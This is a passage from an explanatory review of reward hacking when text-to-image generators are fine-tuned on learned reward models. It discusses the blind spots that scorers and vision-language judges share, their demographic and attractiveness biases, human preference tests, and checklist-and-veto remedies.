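RSA-FT improved every score for all three methods. HPSv2.1 rose too, by seven points with AlignProp, so RSA-FT did more than limit training. But ReFL without RSA-FT beat AlignProp with RSA-FT on all three scores, so the choice of training method mattered more than sharpness. The AlignProp baseline may have had other problems that RSA-FT happened to fix.

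The gains were smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer generator. ReFL lowered its PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37, and RSA-FT brought it back to 22.41. Seventeen people compared images from models trained with and without RSA-FT, for both Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL. They preferred RSA-FT in 57% to 65% of comparisons on looks and 57% to 68% on prompt match. Kim and Sim consider the study too small to be conclusive.

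### Are policy gradients safer than backpropagation?

If sharp directions are a problem, methods that never use the scorer's gradient should be safer. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) hypothesized this in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, after training Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward in several ways. They used 1.5 million prompts and mostly trained until the reward levelled off. The scores below are for test prompts from DiffusionDB.

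| Training method | ImageReward (training reward) | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.170 | 5.783 |
| ReFL (backpropagation) | 1.290 | 5.845 |
| DRaFT (backpropagation) | 0.818 | 5.645 |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 |

ReFL's images often had too much detail and high-frequency noise, but ReFL had also raised the training reward much further than the other methods. DRaFT and the policy gradient make a fairer comparison because they reached nearly the same reward. The aesthetic score fell by 0.14 with DRaFT and rose by 0.14 with the policy gradient. However, the policy-gradient run also included a safeguard that is not part of DRaFT, the original denoising loss.

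*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* also supports the hypothesis, since its policy-gradient method had better held-out scores than AlignProp at the same training reward. But policy gradients don't prevent reward hacking. In the *PRDP* experiment, DDPO pushed both held-out scores well below the base model's. He et al. show that Flow-GRPO, trained to render text correctly, produced noisy images with blurred backgrounds, even though it used only the text reader's scores and had no gradient to exploit.

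*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) points out that policy gradient updates are also noisy, so features that the reward ignores can drift at random. The drift accumulates and limits how much a model can be fine-tuned. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning used so much KL in Gao's experiments, since random changes move a model away from its starting point without improving its score.

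Speed also confounds the comparison, because backpropagation raises the reward much faster and so usually moves the model much further in the same training time. With the same reward and KL penalty, both approaches have the same optimum and differ only in how they reach it. Access to gradients probably makes pixel-level flaws in the reward model easier to exploit. But a policy gradient can amplify a bias towards saturated colours or dark backgrounds from scores alone, because the generator's ordinary samples already vary in saturation and darkness.

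## Can all the judges make the same mistake?

All the judges can make the same mistake on a single pair of images. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) shows two pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 made for the prompt "a book and a teddy bear". Annotators labelled one good and the other bad, but CLIP, BLIP-2, ImageReward and PickScore all scored the bad one higher.

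The pair comes from TIA2, a benchmark of 550 prompts with 50 images each. Three annotators judged whether each image matched its prompt, and the majority decided the label. The table gives the chance that a scorer ranks a good image above a bad one for the same prompt, which would be 50% with random guessing.

| Scorer | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 67.1 | 59.5 | 71.7 |
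| BLIP-2 | 68.3 | 56.5 | 61.3 |
| ImageReward | 76.1 | 65.7 | 77.4 |
| PickScore | 74.7 | 73.1 | 78.5 |

The two judges trained on human choices did better than the other two, but all four did worst on counting. If fine-tuning made a generator worse at counting, a panel of these judges might not detect it.

### Four rewards and eight metrics

A mistake matters more when training can exploit it. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues looked for such mistakes by training one generator, Janus-Pro, on four rewards. Janus-Pro builds an image one token at a time, as a language model builds a sentence, instead of removing noise. The rewards were HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, the two together, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Training lasted about 3,000 steps.

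They tracked eight metrics during training. Three were the scorers used as rewards. The other five were PickScore, UnifiedReward, the LAION aesthetic score, an image-quality scorer called DeQA, and VQAScore, which is the probability that a vision-language model answers "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes.

Training on HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the aesthetic score but lowered the detector and ORM scores. Training on the detector or ORM raised that reward but lowered HPSv2, the aesthetic score and DeQA. The mixture of HPSv2 and the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards. The PickScore result is consistent with Ren's grid, where training on HPSv2 lowered PickScore. The metrics in the HPSv2 run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, and Hong and colleagues plot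 the run only up to that point.

A panel of judges works well here because anyone who looked at all eight metrics would have known that something was wrong with the HPSv2 run and roughly what the problem was.

The metrics were much less useful for detecting artefacts. Under every reward, the images contained bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and overlapping outlines, and in one case a human body merged with a bear's head. Hong's group calls this a universal failure of current rewards.

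It is less clear that training caused the artefacts. A separate artefact detector, described below, showed no meaningful improvement during training under any reward, which means that the rewards failed to remove artefacts but not that they added them. Scores on a benchmark of how faithfully images depict reality fell only slightly after HPSv2 training, from 0.764 to 0.757 for the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro and from 0.869 to 0.854 for the 7-billion one. Other models also produce artefacts. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) collects them from several recent generators, including Midjourney, where they most often affect hands and limbs.

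### Clean and faulty pairs

Hong's group tested the scorers directly on 202 pairs of images. Each pair shared a prompt, and people had marked one image as free of artefacts and the other as faulty. A scorer gets one point for scoring the clean image higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise. UnifiedReward, for example, gets 86 points from correct choices and 46 from ties, which is 65% of the possible 202. The last column leaves out the ties.

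| Scorer | Clean higher | Tie | Faulty higher | Accuracy | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% | 53% |
| Aesthetic | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% | 68% |
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 40% | 40% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% | 51% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% | 78% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% | 74% |
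| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% | 78% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% | 81% |

In training, a tie between two images doesn't push the generator toward either one, but a higher score for the faulty image rewards the fault. The half-point rule obscures this difference. The detector and ORM mostly give ties, while HPSv2 scores the faulty image higher nearly half the time.

Random guessing would give 101 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 7. HPSv2's 108 is therefore compatible with guessing. The aesthetic predictor's 84 is 2.4 standard deviations below 101, so the predictor seems to prefer the faulty images slightly. ImageReward is clearly better than chance, so calling the blind spot "universal" is an overstatement. But ImageReward still misses a third of obvious faults, which makes it a weak safeguard. PickScore and HPSv3 were not tested.

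Two judges can have low accuracy without making the same mistakes. Of the 202 pairs, HPSv2 preferred the faulty image in 94 and the aesthetic predictor in 118. These add up to 212, so both judges must have been wrong on at least 10 of the same pairs, but the overlap could be as high as 94.

Several judges failed on the same published pair of images for the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster". HPSv2 gave the clean image 0.227 and the faulty one 0.290. ORM also scored the faulty image higher, and the detector gave both 0.9.

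### ArtifactReward and its effects

ArtifactReward, the best scorer in the table, is an ordinary vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a carefully chosen question. The model answers whether the image contains artefacts, and the score is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Hong and colleagues revised the question they asked the model and left its weights unchanged. They first ran a short question on about 200 labelled images. A program then collected the wrong answers, had a language model suggest what was wrong with the question, and generated revised versions. It kept the versions that gave the correct labels the highest probability and repeated the process. An example of the final wording mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberately surreal images.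 The 202 pairs contain much the same kind of image, so 80% may be optimistic for other generators. *ArtifactLens* (2026) describes a related approach that also needs only hundreds of labels to detect artefacts in images of people.

Hong's group then added ArtifactReward to the training rewards and tested the resulting models on WISE. GPT-4o rates the images in this benchmark for consistency with the prompt (70% of the overall score), realism (20%) and aesthetics (10%). The results for the larger model come from the paper's supplement.

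| Janus-Pro size | Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None (base model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| 1B | HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| 1B | HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| 7B | None (base model) | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| 7B | HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| 7B | HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

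Hong's group found that adding ArtifactReward raised realism and the overall score in every setting it tried, at both sizes. Aesthetics fell in the HPSv2 runs, and the group attributes the drop to less exaggerated colour.

Training the smaller model on HPSv2 alone raised all three WISE scores, including realism, even though its images were oversaturated and full of artefacts. If we treat GPT-4o's ratings as true quality, this run does not meet Laidlaw's formal definition of reward hacking, because the fine-tuned model is better than the base model. The larger model does meet the definition, because its overall score fell.

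A second benchmark, which uses two fine-tuned judges, showed the same split. After HPSv2 training, its ratings for visual quality and prompt match both rose for the smaller model and both fell for the larger one. The same reward can evidently help a weak generator and harm a stronger one. A plausible reason is that the smaller model's images were so poor that HPSv2's scores still separated better images from worse ones, while the larger model had less room to improve, but two model sizes are too few to establish this.

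### What vision-language judges overlook

ArtifactReward, GPT-4o and the judges in the other two benchmarks are all vision-language models. If such models tend to miss the same faults, the gains from ArtifactReward could look larger than they are.

Current models miss some kinds of error. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and a large Qwen3.5 model as judges. The researchers generated good images and used an image editor to add one specific error to each, such as a misspelt shop sign or a shadow pointing towards the light. People checked that every error deserved a lower score. In some settings, the judges failed to lower the score for more than half of the errors. Failures were concentrated in fine visual detail, the arrangement of objects and physical plausibility. Sometimes a judge described the error in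 its explanation but left the score unchanged. The judges did better when they compared the original and edited images side by side, but extra reasoning did not reliably help.

*FineGRAIN* (2025) reports that vision-language models also often overlook distorted bodies, and sometimes explain a distortion they do notice as an optical illusion. For some kinds of failure, the judge was less accurate when it could see the prompt, because it became more inclined to confirm that the image matched it.

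*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured how a shared error can distort a comparison between a fine-tuned model and its base model. The fine-tuned model was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after Flow-GRPO training with an object detector as the reward. The base model generated 16 images per prompt, and a vision-language model picked one. People found that the picked images were correct 5.5 percentage points less often than the fine-tuned model's images. The gap was almost twice as large with a judge based on an object detector, and it disappeared with a judge based on a vision-language model.

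Each automatic judge favoured results that a model of the same kind had helped produce. The detector judge rejected more of the base model's correct images than of the fine-tuned model's. The vision-language judge accepted more of the picker's mistakes. Bhatnagar chose the picker and the judge from different model families, InternVL and Qwen, to make them independent. But that version of InternVL contains a Qwen language model, so the two were not fully independent.

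### Detail that the prompt doesn't mention

Some shared errors may follow from the way the judges compare images with text. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that scorers built on CLIP and BLIP give low scores to richly detailed images. They treat CLIP's score as a ratio of quantities of information:

$$\text{CLIP}(x,y) \approx \frac{I(x;y)}{\sqrt{I(x)\,I(y)}}$$

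Here $I(x)$ is the information in the prompt, $I(y)$ the information in the image and $I(x;y)$ the information they share. Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information and the image shows all of them. If the image shows nothing else, the score is $4/\sqrt{4 \cdot 4} = 1$. If it adds 5 units of background, texture and light, the score falls to $4/\sqrt{4 \cdot 9} \approx 0.67$, although the image matches the prompt as well as before. This is a loose analogy for how CLIP works, so the argument depends on the experiments.

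Ba's group used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo to generate images from ordinary prompts and from versions to which a language model had added detail. With the detailed prompts, CLIP's average score fell from 0.340 to 0.326 and ImageReward's fell from 0.955 to 0.914. HPSv2 dropped only from 0.277 to 0.276, and PickScore from 22.03 to 22.01. Training the same generator on PickScore raised PickScore by 0.69, so a drop of 0.02 is negligible. The aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt, rose from 6.56 to 6.78.

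In another test, each pair contained a detailed image from a newer generator and an image that a user had preferred in Pick-a-Pic. CLIP scored the detailed image higher in 53% of pairs, ImageReward in 58%, HPSv2 in 72% and PickScore in 75%. The supposed flaw is therefore clear in CLIP, weaker in ImageReward and hard to find in HPSv2 and PickScore.

The test also assumes that the detailed image is the better one. The same assumption determines the correct answer in two of the three kinds of comparison used to measure accuracy, and ICT and HP, the scorers that Ba's group built, score 100% on both. On the third kind, where users had chosen between the images, ICT and HP agree with the users' choice about 65% of the time, compared with 67% for HPSv2 and 75% for PickScore. Their overall accuracies of about 88% are therefore weak evidence that ICT and HP predict people's choices better than the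 older models do. The assumption has some human support, because ten annotators preferred images from an HP-trained generator to the base model's 71% of the time.

### Biases about the people in the picture

A prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" leaves the person's race and sex open, and a neutral judge would have no reason to change either. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this by keeping the generator's weights fixed and adjusting only its starting noise to raise a given score. They began with noise that produced an Asian, Black or Latino person, and used a classifier to label the person's apparent race after the adjustment. The table gives the share of images labelled White afterwards, averaged over the three starting groups. The last row is a control that only increases fine texture.

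| Score being raised | Labelled White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 89% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| CLIP | 36% |
| PickScore | 21% |
| Aesthetic | 20% |
| Fine texture (control) | 20% |

HPSv2 and ImageReward have different backbones and annotators, yet they share this bias. If one were the training reward and the other the held-out judge, the judge would probably score the drift favorably. Both also ranked White faces highest when Abdel Magid and colleagues scored matched sets of faces, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". PickScore has the same kind of backbone as HPSv2 but barely differs from the control. A different backbone therefore does little to guarantee that two judges make different mistakes.

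Raising PickScore increased the share of sexualised or otherwise unsafe images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, the largest increase of any score tested.

These results depend on the classifier, which is itself based on CLIP, and on generated images, which can mislead. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, changed only skin lightness in otherwise identical pictures. The LAION aesthetic predictor strongly favoured darker skin on generated faces, but on real photographs the effect was 6.5 times smaller and went the other way. Skin lightness is not the same as race, and Xu says the result neither confirms nor refutes the racial bias that Abdel Magid's group found. But it is a reason to repeat audits on photographs.

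Attractiveness is a more widely shared bias. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) edited 40 facial attributes one at a time. Attractiveness was the attribute most strongly correlated with the score for HPSv2.1, PickScore, HPSv3 and MPS, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.68. ImageReward's correlation was only 0.30. Optimizing one generator's starting noise for HPSv2.1 raised the score on the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", but the images stopped matching the prompt. Their average attractiveness, as estimated by a classifier, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

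People have the same bias. In a study with 47 participants, Mannering and colleagues mixed real photographs with generated faces and told participants that all the faces were generated. Participants ranked the real faces they found attractive above the other real faces, even when the instructions asked only about image quality. The effect was smaller than when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference, so better instructions could reduce the bias in future training data. The bias is an error in a model that checks whether an image fits its prompt, but not in one that predicts which picture people will choose.

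### Visible signs of reward hacking

Some errors that the judges share are easy to see in a set of images even when they don't show up in the scores. The table lists the main signs of these errors and the rewards that led to them in published experiments.

| Sign | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Saturated colour and strong contrast | HPSv2, HPSv3 |
| Too much fine detail, or noise that resembles it | ImageReward, with ReFL |
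| Bent, duplicated or merged objects | HPSv2, object detector, ORM |
| Simplified or missing backgrounds | Object detector and rule-based rewards |
| One style, palette or layout for every image | Aesthetic score, PickScore without a KL penalty |

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction, in which preference models tend to cause recurring styles and colours, and rule-based rewards tend to cause missing backgrounds and repeated structures. The sampler can also cause excess detail. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes work suggesting that random noise added during training leaves grain in the images, which a preference model may mistake for texture.

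Judges are more likely to disagree about colour than about artefacts. In experiments on filling in missing parts of images, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) found that PickScore favours dim lighting, muted colours and simple compositions. PickScore might therefore penalise the saturation that HPSv2 encourages. The only known way to offset the judges' weakness on artefacts is to use a scorer built to detect them.

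A judge that scores one image at a time cannot detect a loss of variety. Suppose a generator produces two very different pictures equally often, and a judge gives both a score of 22. If fine-tuning makes the generator produce only the first, the average is still 22. Adding ten more such judges would not help, because their scores would be averaged in the same way. A drift towards White or attractive faces likewise shows up only when someone compares many images.

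### What agreement can show

A rise in a held-out score shows that the gain is not entirely due to an error that only the training judge makes, but the two judges may still share a bias. Adding more judges reduces this uncertainty only up to a point, because averaging cancels the errors that judges make separately and leaves the ones they share. In the earlier illustration with invented variances, the average of $n$ judges has a correlation with true quality of

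$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4}{0.7 + 0.3/n}}$$

For one judge this is 0.63, and for two it is 0.69. An unlimited number of judges would reach only 0.76, which corresponds to choosing the better of two images 77% of the time, compared with 72% for one judge. Replacing one judge with another that makes different errors can help more than adding several similar judges.

Disagreement between held-out scores is often easier to interpret than agreement. In Hong's HPSv2 run, for example, the detector and ORM scores fell. If every held-out score had risen, the artefacts could still have been there, because most of the scorers are barely sensitive to them.

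Human raters would notice an extra arm more reliably than HPSv2 does. But preference models learned some of their biases from people, and raters who see one attractive portrait at a time could approve of the same drift.

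## Do people prefer the fine-tuned images?

People prefer the fine-tuned images in some experiments, but the outcome depends on the generator and on what the training rewards. In 2024, raters clearly preferred Stable Diffusion 2 fine-tuned on ImageReward to the original model. On newer generators, training on a preference model alone has mostly improved the images little or not at all, and some rewards have made them much worse. The largest human test so far found a gain, but the generator it tested was also rewarded for following the prompt.

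### Early results on Stable Diffusion 2

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang and colleagues generated images for 400 prompts and had five raters compare each pair. The raters preferred images from the policy-gradient model, which was trained on ImageReward, to those from the base model 80.3% of the time.

But people's preferences among the fine-tuned models didn't follow the training reward. ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score but came fourth of five methods in human preference. The method that came second with people scored only 0.438, about a third of ReFL's score. It trains on images from the original base model, weighted by their scores, which limits how far it can exploit ImageReward's errors.

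The test was also favourable to ImageReward. Zhang and colleagues based their rating guidelines on those for ImageReward's annotators, and told raters that realistic shapes and attractive looks usually matter more than matching the prompt. Raters also compared single images, so they couldn't see that skin tones had become less varied overall. A measure of imbalance, which is zero when all skin tones are equally common, rose from 0.567 to 0.659 after training on ImageReward.

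### Votes on Stable Diffusion 3.5

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues trained a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 1,000 steps on each of several rewards. The best model's reward combined PickScore with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, which a vision-language model answers, about whether the image contains what the prompt asks for. People compared this model with each of the others, casting 1,899 votes in all.

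People didn't directly compare a model trained on preferences alone with the base model, but the Bradley–Terry model gives an estimate. People chose the combined model over the base model by 425 votes to 335, odds of 1.27, and over the PickScore-trained model by 154 to 120, odds of 1.28. Dividing 1.27 by 1.28 gives odds of 0.99 for the PickScore-trained model against the base model, which is about even. The table shows the same estimate for the other rewards, next to the direct comparisons by Gemini 3 Flash. The last row is for a mixture of PickScore, HPSv3, ImageReward and UnifiedReward-2.0.

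| Training reward | Human votes for the combined model over this one | Estimated human win rate against the base model | Gemini's win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 56.2% | 50% | 52.2% |
| HPSv3 | 63.0% | 43% | 32.9% |
| ImageReward | 95.5% | 6% | 32.8% |
| Four preference models | 70.2% | 35% | 38.2% |

The estimates for PickScore and HPSv3 have margins of error of seven or eight points, so only the other two models are clearly worse than the base model. Mixing four preference models did not prevent the images from getting worse. Gemini rated the HPSv3 and ImageReward models equally bad, but people rated the ImageReward model far worse than the HPSv3 model.

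The combined model won 55.9% of 760 human votes against the base model. Ban and colleagues collected 496 of those votes after a first batch came out close to even. Adding votes because a result is close makes the final figure a little less trustworthy.

So ImageReward helped Stable Diffusion 2 but badly damaged Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The training methods and safeguards differed, but the Janus-Pro results were similar, with HPSv2 helping the smaller model and harming the larger one.

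An older preference model may be inaccurate on newer images. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) tested several preference models on 1,000 pairs of images from recent generators. ImageReward matched people's preferences on 54.0% of the pairs, HPSv2 on 54.7%, PickScore on 58.6% and HPSv3 on 60.2%. ImageReward was only slightly above chance, though the benchmark leaves out easy pairs, which lowers all of these figures.

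Preference-only training sometimes works on newer generators. On FLUX.1-dev, with Gemini as the judge, the PickScore-trained model had a 60.8% win rate against the base model, but the HPSv3-trained model and the four-reward mixture only matched the base model. The human votes did not cover FLUX.1-dev.

### FLUX.2-dev trained on preferences alone

The largest human test took place on Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, compare images from two unnamed models and vote. According to its *FAQ*, Arena turns these votes into Bradley–Terry ratings, which are similar to Elo ratings in chess.

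The test comes from Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. All six authors are affiliated with the company that runs Arena. They trained a new preference model on about five million of the site's votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. Its backbone is Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model much larger than the backbones of PickScore and HPSv3. During training, they randomly made small changes to the images' colours and added a little pixel noise, which made the model less sensitive to superficial features.

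They then fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, to maximize either this Arena reward or PickScore. Training used DiffusionNFT, 10,000 prompts from the site and 150 steps of 1,152 images each. Every 30 steps, they generated images for 1,000 other prompts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each image with the base model's. Gemini judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a pair counts as half a win if the two verdicts differ.

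With both preference models, the training reward kept rising while the win rate against the base model soon levelled off and then fell. The model trained on PickScore had a win rate below 50% at every checkpoint. Both fine-tuned models had a win rate below 50% on following the prompt, and it got worse with training, even though the model trained on the Arena reward at least matched the base model on looks throughout. Ban and colleagues attribute this to the use of a single score, which lets better looks make up for missing content.

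A second judge, GPT-5.4, gave a different picture of the best checkpoints. The table shows win rates against the base model, with 95% intervals.

| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena reward | 50.7% (48.0 to 53.3) | 41.7% (39.4 to 44.1) |
| PickScore | 46.1% (43.4 to 48.7) | 51.7% (49.2 to 54.1) |

Each judge found a clear loss for one model and a near tie for the other, but the two judges disagreed about which model lost.

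Random errors can't explain the reversal. Suppose people prefer the fine-tuned image for a share $p$ of prompts, and a judge agrees with them with probability $a$, whichever image they prefer. The judge's win rate is then

$$w = \tfrac{1}{2} + (2a-1)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

If $a$ is 0.7 and people prefer the fine-tuned image 60% of the time, that image wins 54% of the judge's comparisons. Such errors pull every win rate towards 50%, but they don't change which of two models comes out ahead. At least one of the judges must therefore have a systematic bias for or against something the training changed.

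An accuracy of 0.7 is realistic. Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 70.4% of the time and GPT-5 66.8% when both images came from the same generator. When the images came from different generators, agreement was 79.7% and 75.6%, respectively. Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model is probably closer to the same-generator case. Newer versions don't necessarily do much better. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports 75.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro across both kinds of pair, compared with 74.4% for Gemini 3 Pro.

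Ban and colleagues also tried a recipe released with DiffusionNFT. It optimises PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore together, adding GenEval's object checks in one stage and a text reader in another. Its win rate was 29.0% with Gemini as the judge and 39.6% with GPT-5.4, lower than the win rates from training on either preference model alone.

That is striking because a similar mixture had looked very good on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where Zheng and colleagues trained on the same five rewards and reported gains on all three held-out scorers. Compared with the base model using classifier-free guidance, the aesthetic score rose from 5.36 to 6.01, ImageReward from 0.85 to 1.49 and UnifiedReward from 3.03 to 3.49. All three final scores were higher than those of FLUX.1-dev, a much larger model.

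The two experiments used different generators, prompts and amounts of training, so the recipe may really have improved the weaker generator and harmed the stronger one. But there are no human votes on Zheng's model, so ImageReward and UnifiedReward may also have made the same errors as the training rewards.

Preference-only training made Ideogram 4, a strong generator from another company, worse according to both judges. The model trained on the Arena reward won 26.6% of comparisons judged by Gemini and 28.5% of those judged by GPT-5.4. The model trained on PickScore won 33.4% and 40.3%, respectively. These runs even included an extra reward for rendering text correctly, because fine-tuning had damaged that ability.

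### Checklists, gates and vetoes

The remedy begins with a checklist like the one in *Arena-T2I Hard*. Before training, Gemini 3 Pro splits each prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average. One prompt is for a colouring-book page with a mandala made of tiny skulls, cassettes and keys, so its questions include "Are there skulls in the image?" and "Are the skulls tiny?" During training, Qwen3.6-27B answers them. If there are no skulls, the question about their size also counts as a "no". The faithfulness reward is the share of questions answered "yes".

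This reward didn't work well alone. Training without a preference model gave win rates of 36.6% with Gemini and 36.7% with GPT-5.4, and the images lost detail. Combining the reward with a preference model worked much better but encouraged clutter, since an extra object can make a requested item easier to recognise. For example, one prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the model added a solid wooden horse on the table.

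A second checklist therefore covers things that should be absent. For the colouring-book page, one question is whether the background is plain white with nothing else added. Applying these constraints to every prompt stripped out pleasant background detail, so Ban and colleagues added a gate based on the user's intent. Gemini 3.1 Pro labels each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and only strict prompts, about 31% of the total, use the constraint reward. "Cat in red moccasins" is open, while a prompt for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background" is strict. Two of the authors checked 400 labels by hand and agreed with Gemini on whether a prompt was strict 89.5% of the time.

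The three rewards have different scales, so the software first converts each to a standard score, $z$, by subtracting its average over the batch and dividing by its standard deviation. With $g = 1$ for a strict prompt and $g = 0$ otherwise, the total reward is

$$R = z_{\text{pref}} + z_{\text{faith}} + g\, z_{\text{constr}}$$

The next step targets specific kinds of reward hacking. Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of the best model so far and found two recurring problems: unrequested garbled text, and images that looked like photographs when the prompt asked for another style. The drift towards photographs may come from the votes. Arena classifies roughly 43% of its prompts as photorealistic or cinematic, so a preference model trained on the site's votes could easily learn to favour photographic detail.

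The remedy uses a detector for each problem. The text detector examines one image at a time. The style detector compares the image with the base model's version and only applies to prompts that ask for a non-photographic style. If either detector finds its flaw, $v = 1$, and the preference score becomes

$$\bar z_{\text{pref}} = z_{\text{pref}} - v\,\max(z_{\text{pref}}, 0)$$

The veto lowers a flawed image's preference score to 0 if it is positive, such as 1.5, and leaves it unchanged if it is negative, such as −0.7. A flawless image gets no bonus for passing the check, since a bonus would give the generator something new to exploit. When Ban and colleagues replaced the veto with such a bonus, Gemini's win rate fell from 63.5% to 52.6% with the Arena reward, and from 57.1% to 41.9% with PickScore.

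The veto lowers a flawed image's preference score only to the batch average, so the image can still have a positive total if it does well on the checklists.

Finally, they averaged the weights that training had added to the models with and without vetoes. The table gives win rates against the base model, in percent. Each row adds to the method in the row above, except the last, which averages the models from the two rows before it.

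| Training reward | Gemini, Arena reward | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena reward | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference model alone | 50.7 | 46.1 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| Faithfulness checklist added | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| Gated constraints added | 64.2 | 58.1 | 56.1 | 61.1 |
| Vetoes added | 63.5 | 57.1 | 56.7 | 58.5 |
| Weight average | 66.0 | 62.6 | 57.2 | 62.3 |

The faithfulness checklist accounts for much of the improvement. The gain from the constraints is less certain because the paper's text reports that they raised Gemini's win rate by 7.1 points with the Arena reward and 4.9 with PickScore, but its table shows 5.3 and 0.4. Adding vetoes didn't improve the overall win rate. With them, the model won more often because of clean text but less often because of composition.

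Averaging helped partly because the two models often failed on different prompts. The model without vetoes clearly lost on 204 prompts and the one with vetoes on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. As a control, Ban and colleagues averaged two checkpoints from a single run. With PickScore this gave 56.1%, well below the 62.6% from averaging the two different models. With the Arena reward it gave 64.4%, and the difference from 66.0% could be chance.

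The win rates judged by Gemini are probably a little too high. Ban and colleagues also used Gemini to choose the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts, which could add a point or so. They used Gemini models to filter the training prompts, write the checklists and set the gates as well. With GPT-5.4, the held-out judge, every combined model still beats the base model.

The best preference model still depends on the judge. In four of the five rows, the Arena reward does better under Gemini and PickScore does better under GPT-5.4. On Ideogram 4, the two judges also gave opposite results on whether the Arena reward with a faithfulness checklist helped, with win rates of 40.1% under Gemini and 57.9% under GPT-5.4. Adding gated constraints raised these to 55.3% and 62.3%.

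The gains were smaller on 791 prompts from *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, which were not used for training or choosing checkpoints. The averaged model won 60.1% of the time. The preference-only model won 52.7% of the time, which is within the margin of error of a tie. Ban and colleagues suggest that a checklist can help less with these prompts, which are simpler.

All of these results come from one training run per setting, so differences of two or three points between rows may not be repeatable.

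### Does a larger preference dataset help?

Ban and colleagues repeated the training with earlier versions of their preference model to see whether more votes make a better reward. Each run included the faithfulness checklist and gated constraints, and Gemini judged the results.

| Votes used | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 53.7% |
| About 100,000 | 60.7% |
| About 500,000 | 61.1% |
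| About 5.6 million | 64.2% |

More votes helped, but most of the gain came early. The first tenfold increase added 7.0 points, and the last elevenfold increase added 3.1.

All four versions are checkpoints from a single pass through the votes in batches of 1,032, so the smallest, with 10,000 votes, had received only about ten updates to its weights. A model trained to completion on 10,000 votes might do better. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of more data and more training.

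The number of prompts used to fine-tune the generator seems to matter less. With PickScore as the preference model, the averaged model won 61.5% of comparisons with Gemini using 1,000 prompts and 62.6% using 10,000.

### The live test

Ban and colleagues then put their models on the public leaderboard, where users voted without knowing which model had made each image. FLUX.2-dev scored 1132.8 before fine-tuning. The version fine-tuned with the checklists and gates scored 1190.3, and the weight average scored 1202.1. The margins of error are about 13 or 14 points, so both fine-tuned versions clearly improve on the base model, but the 11.8-point gap between them could be due to chance.

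On the usual Elo scale, a lead of $\Delta$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

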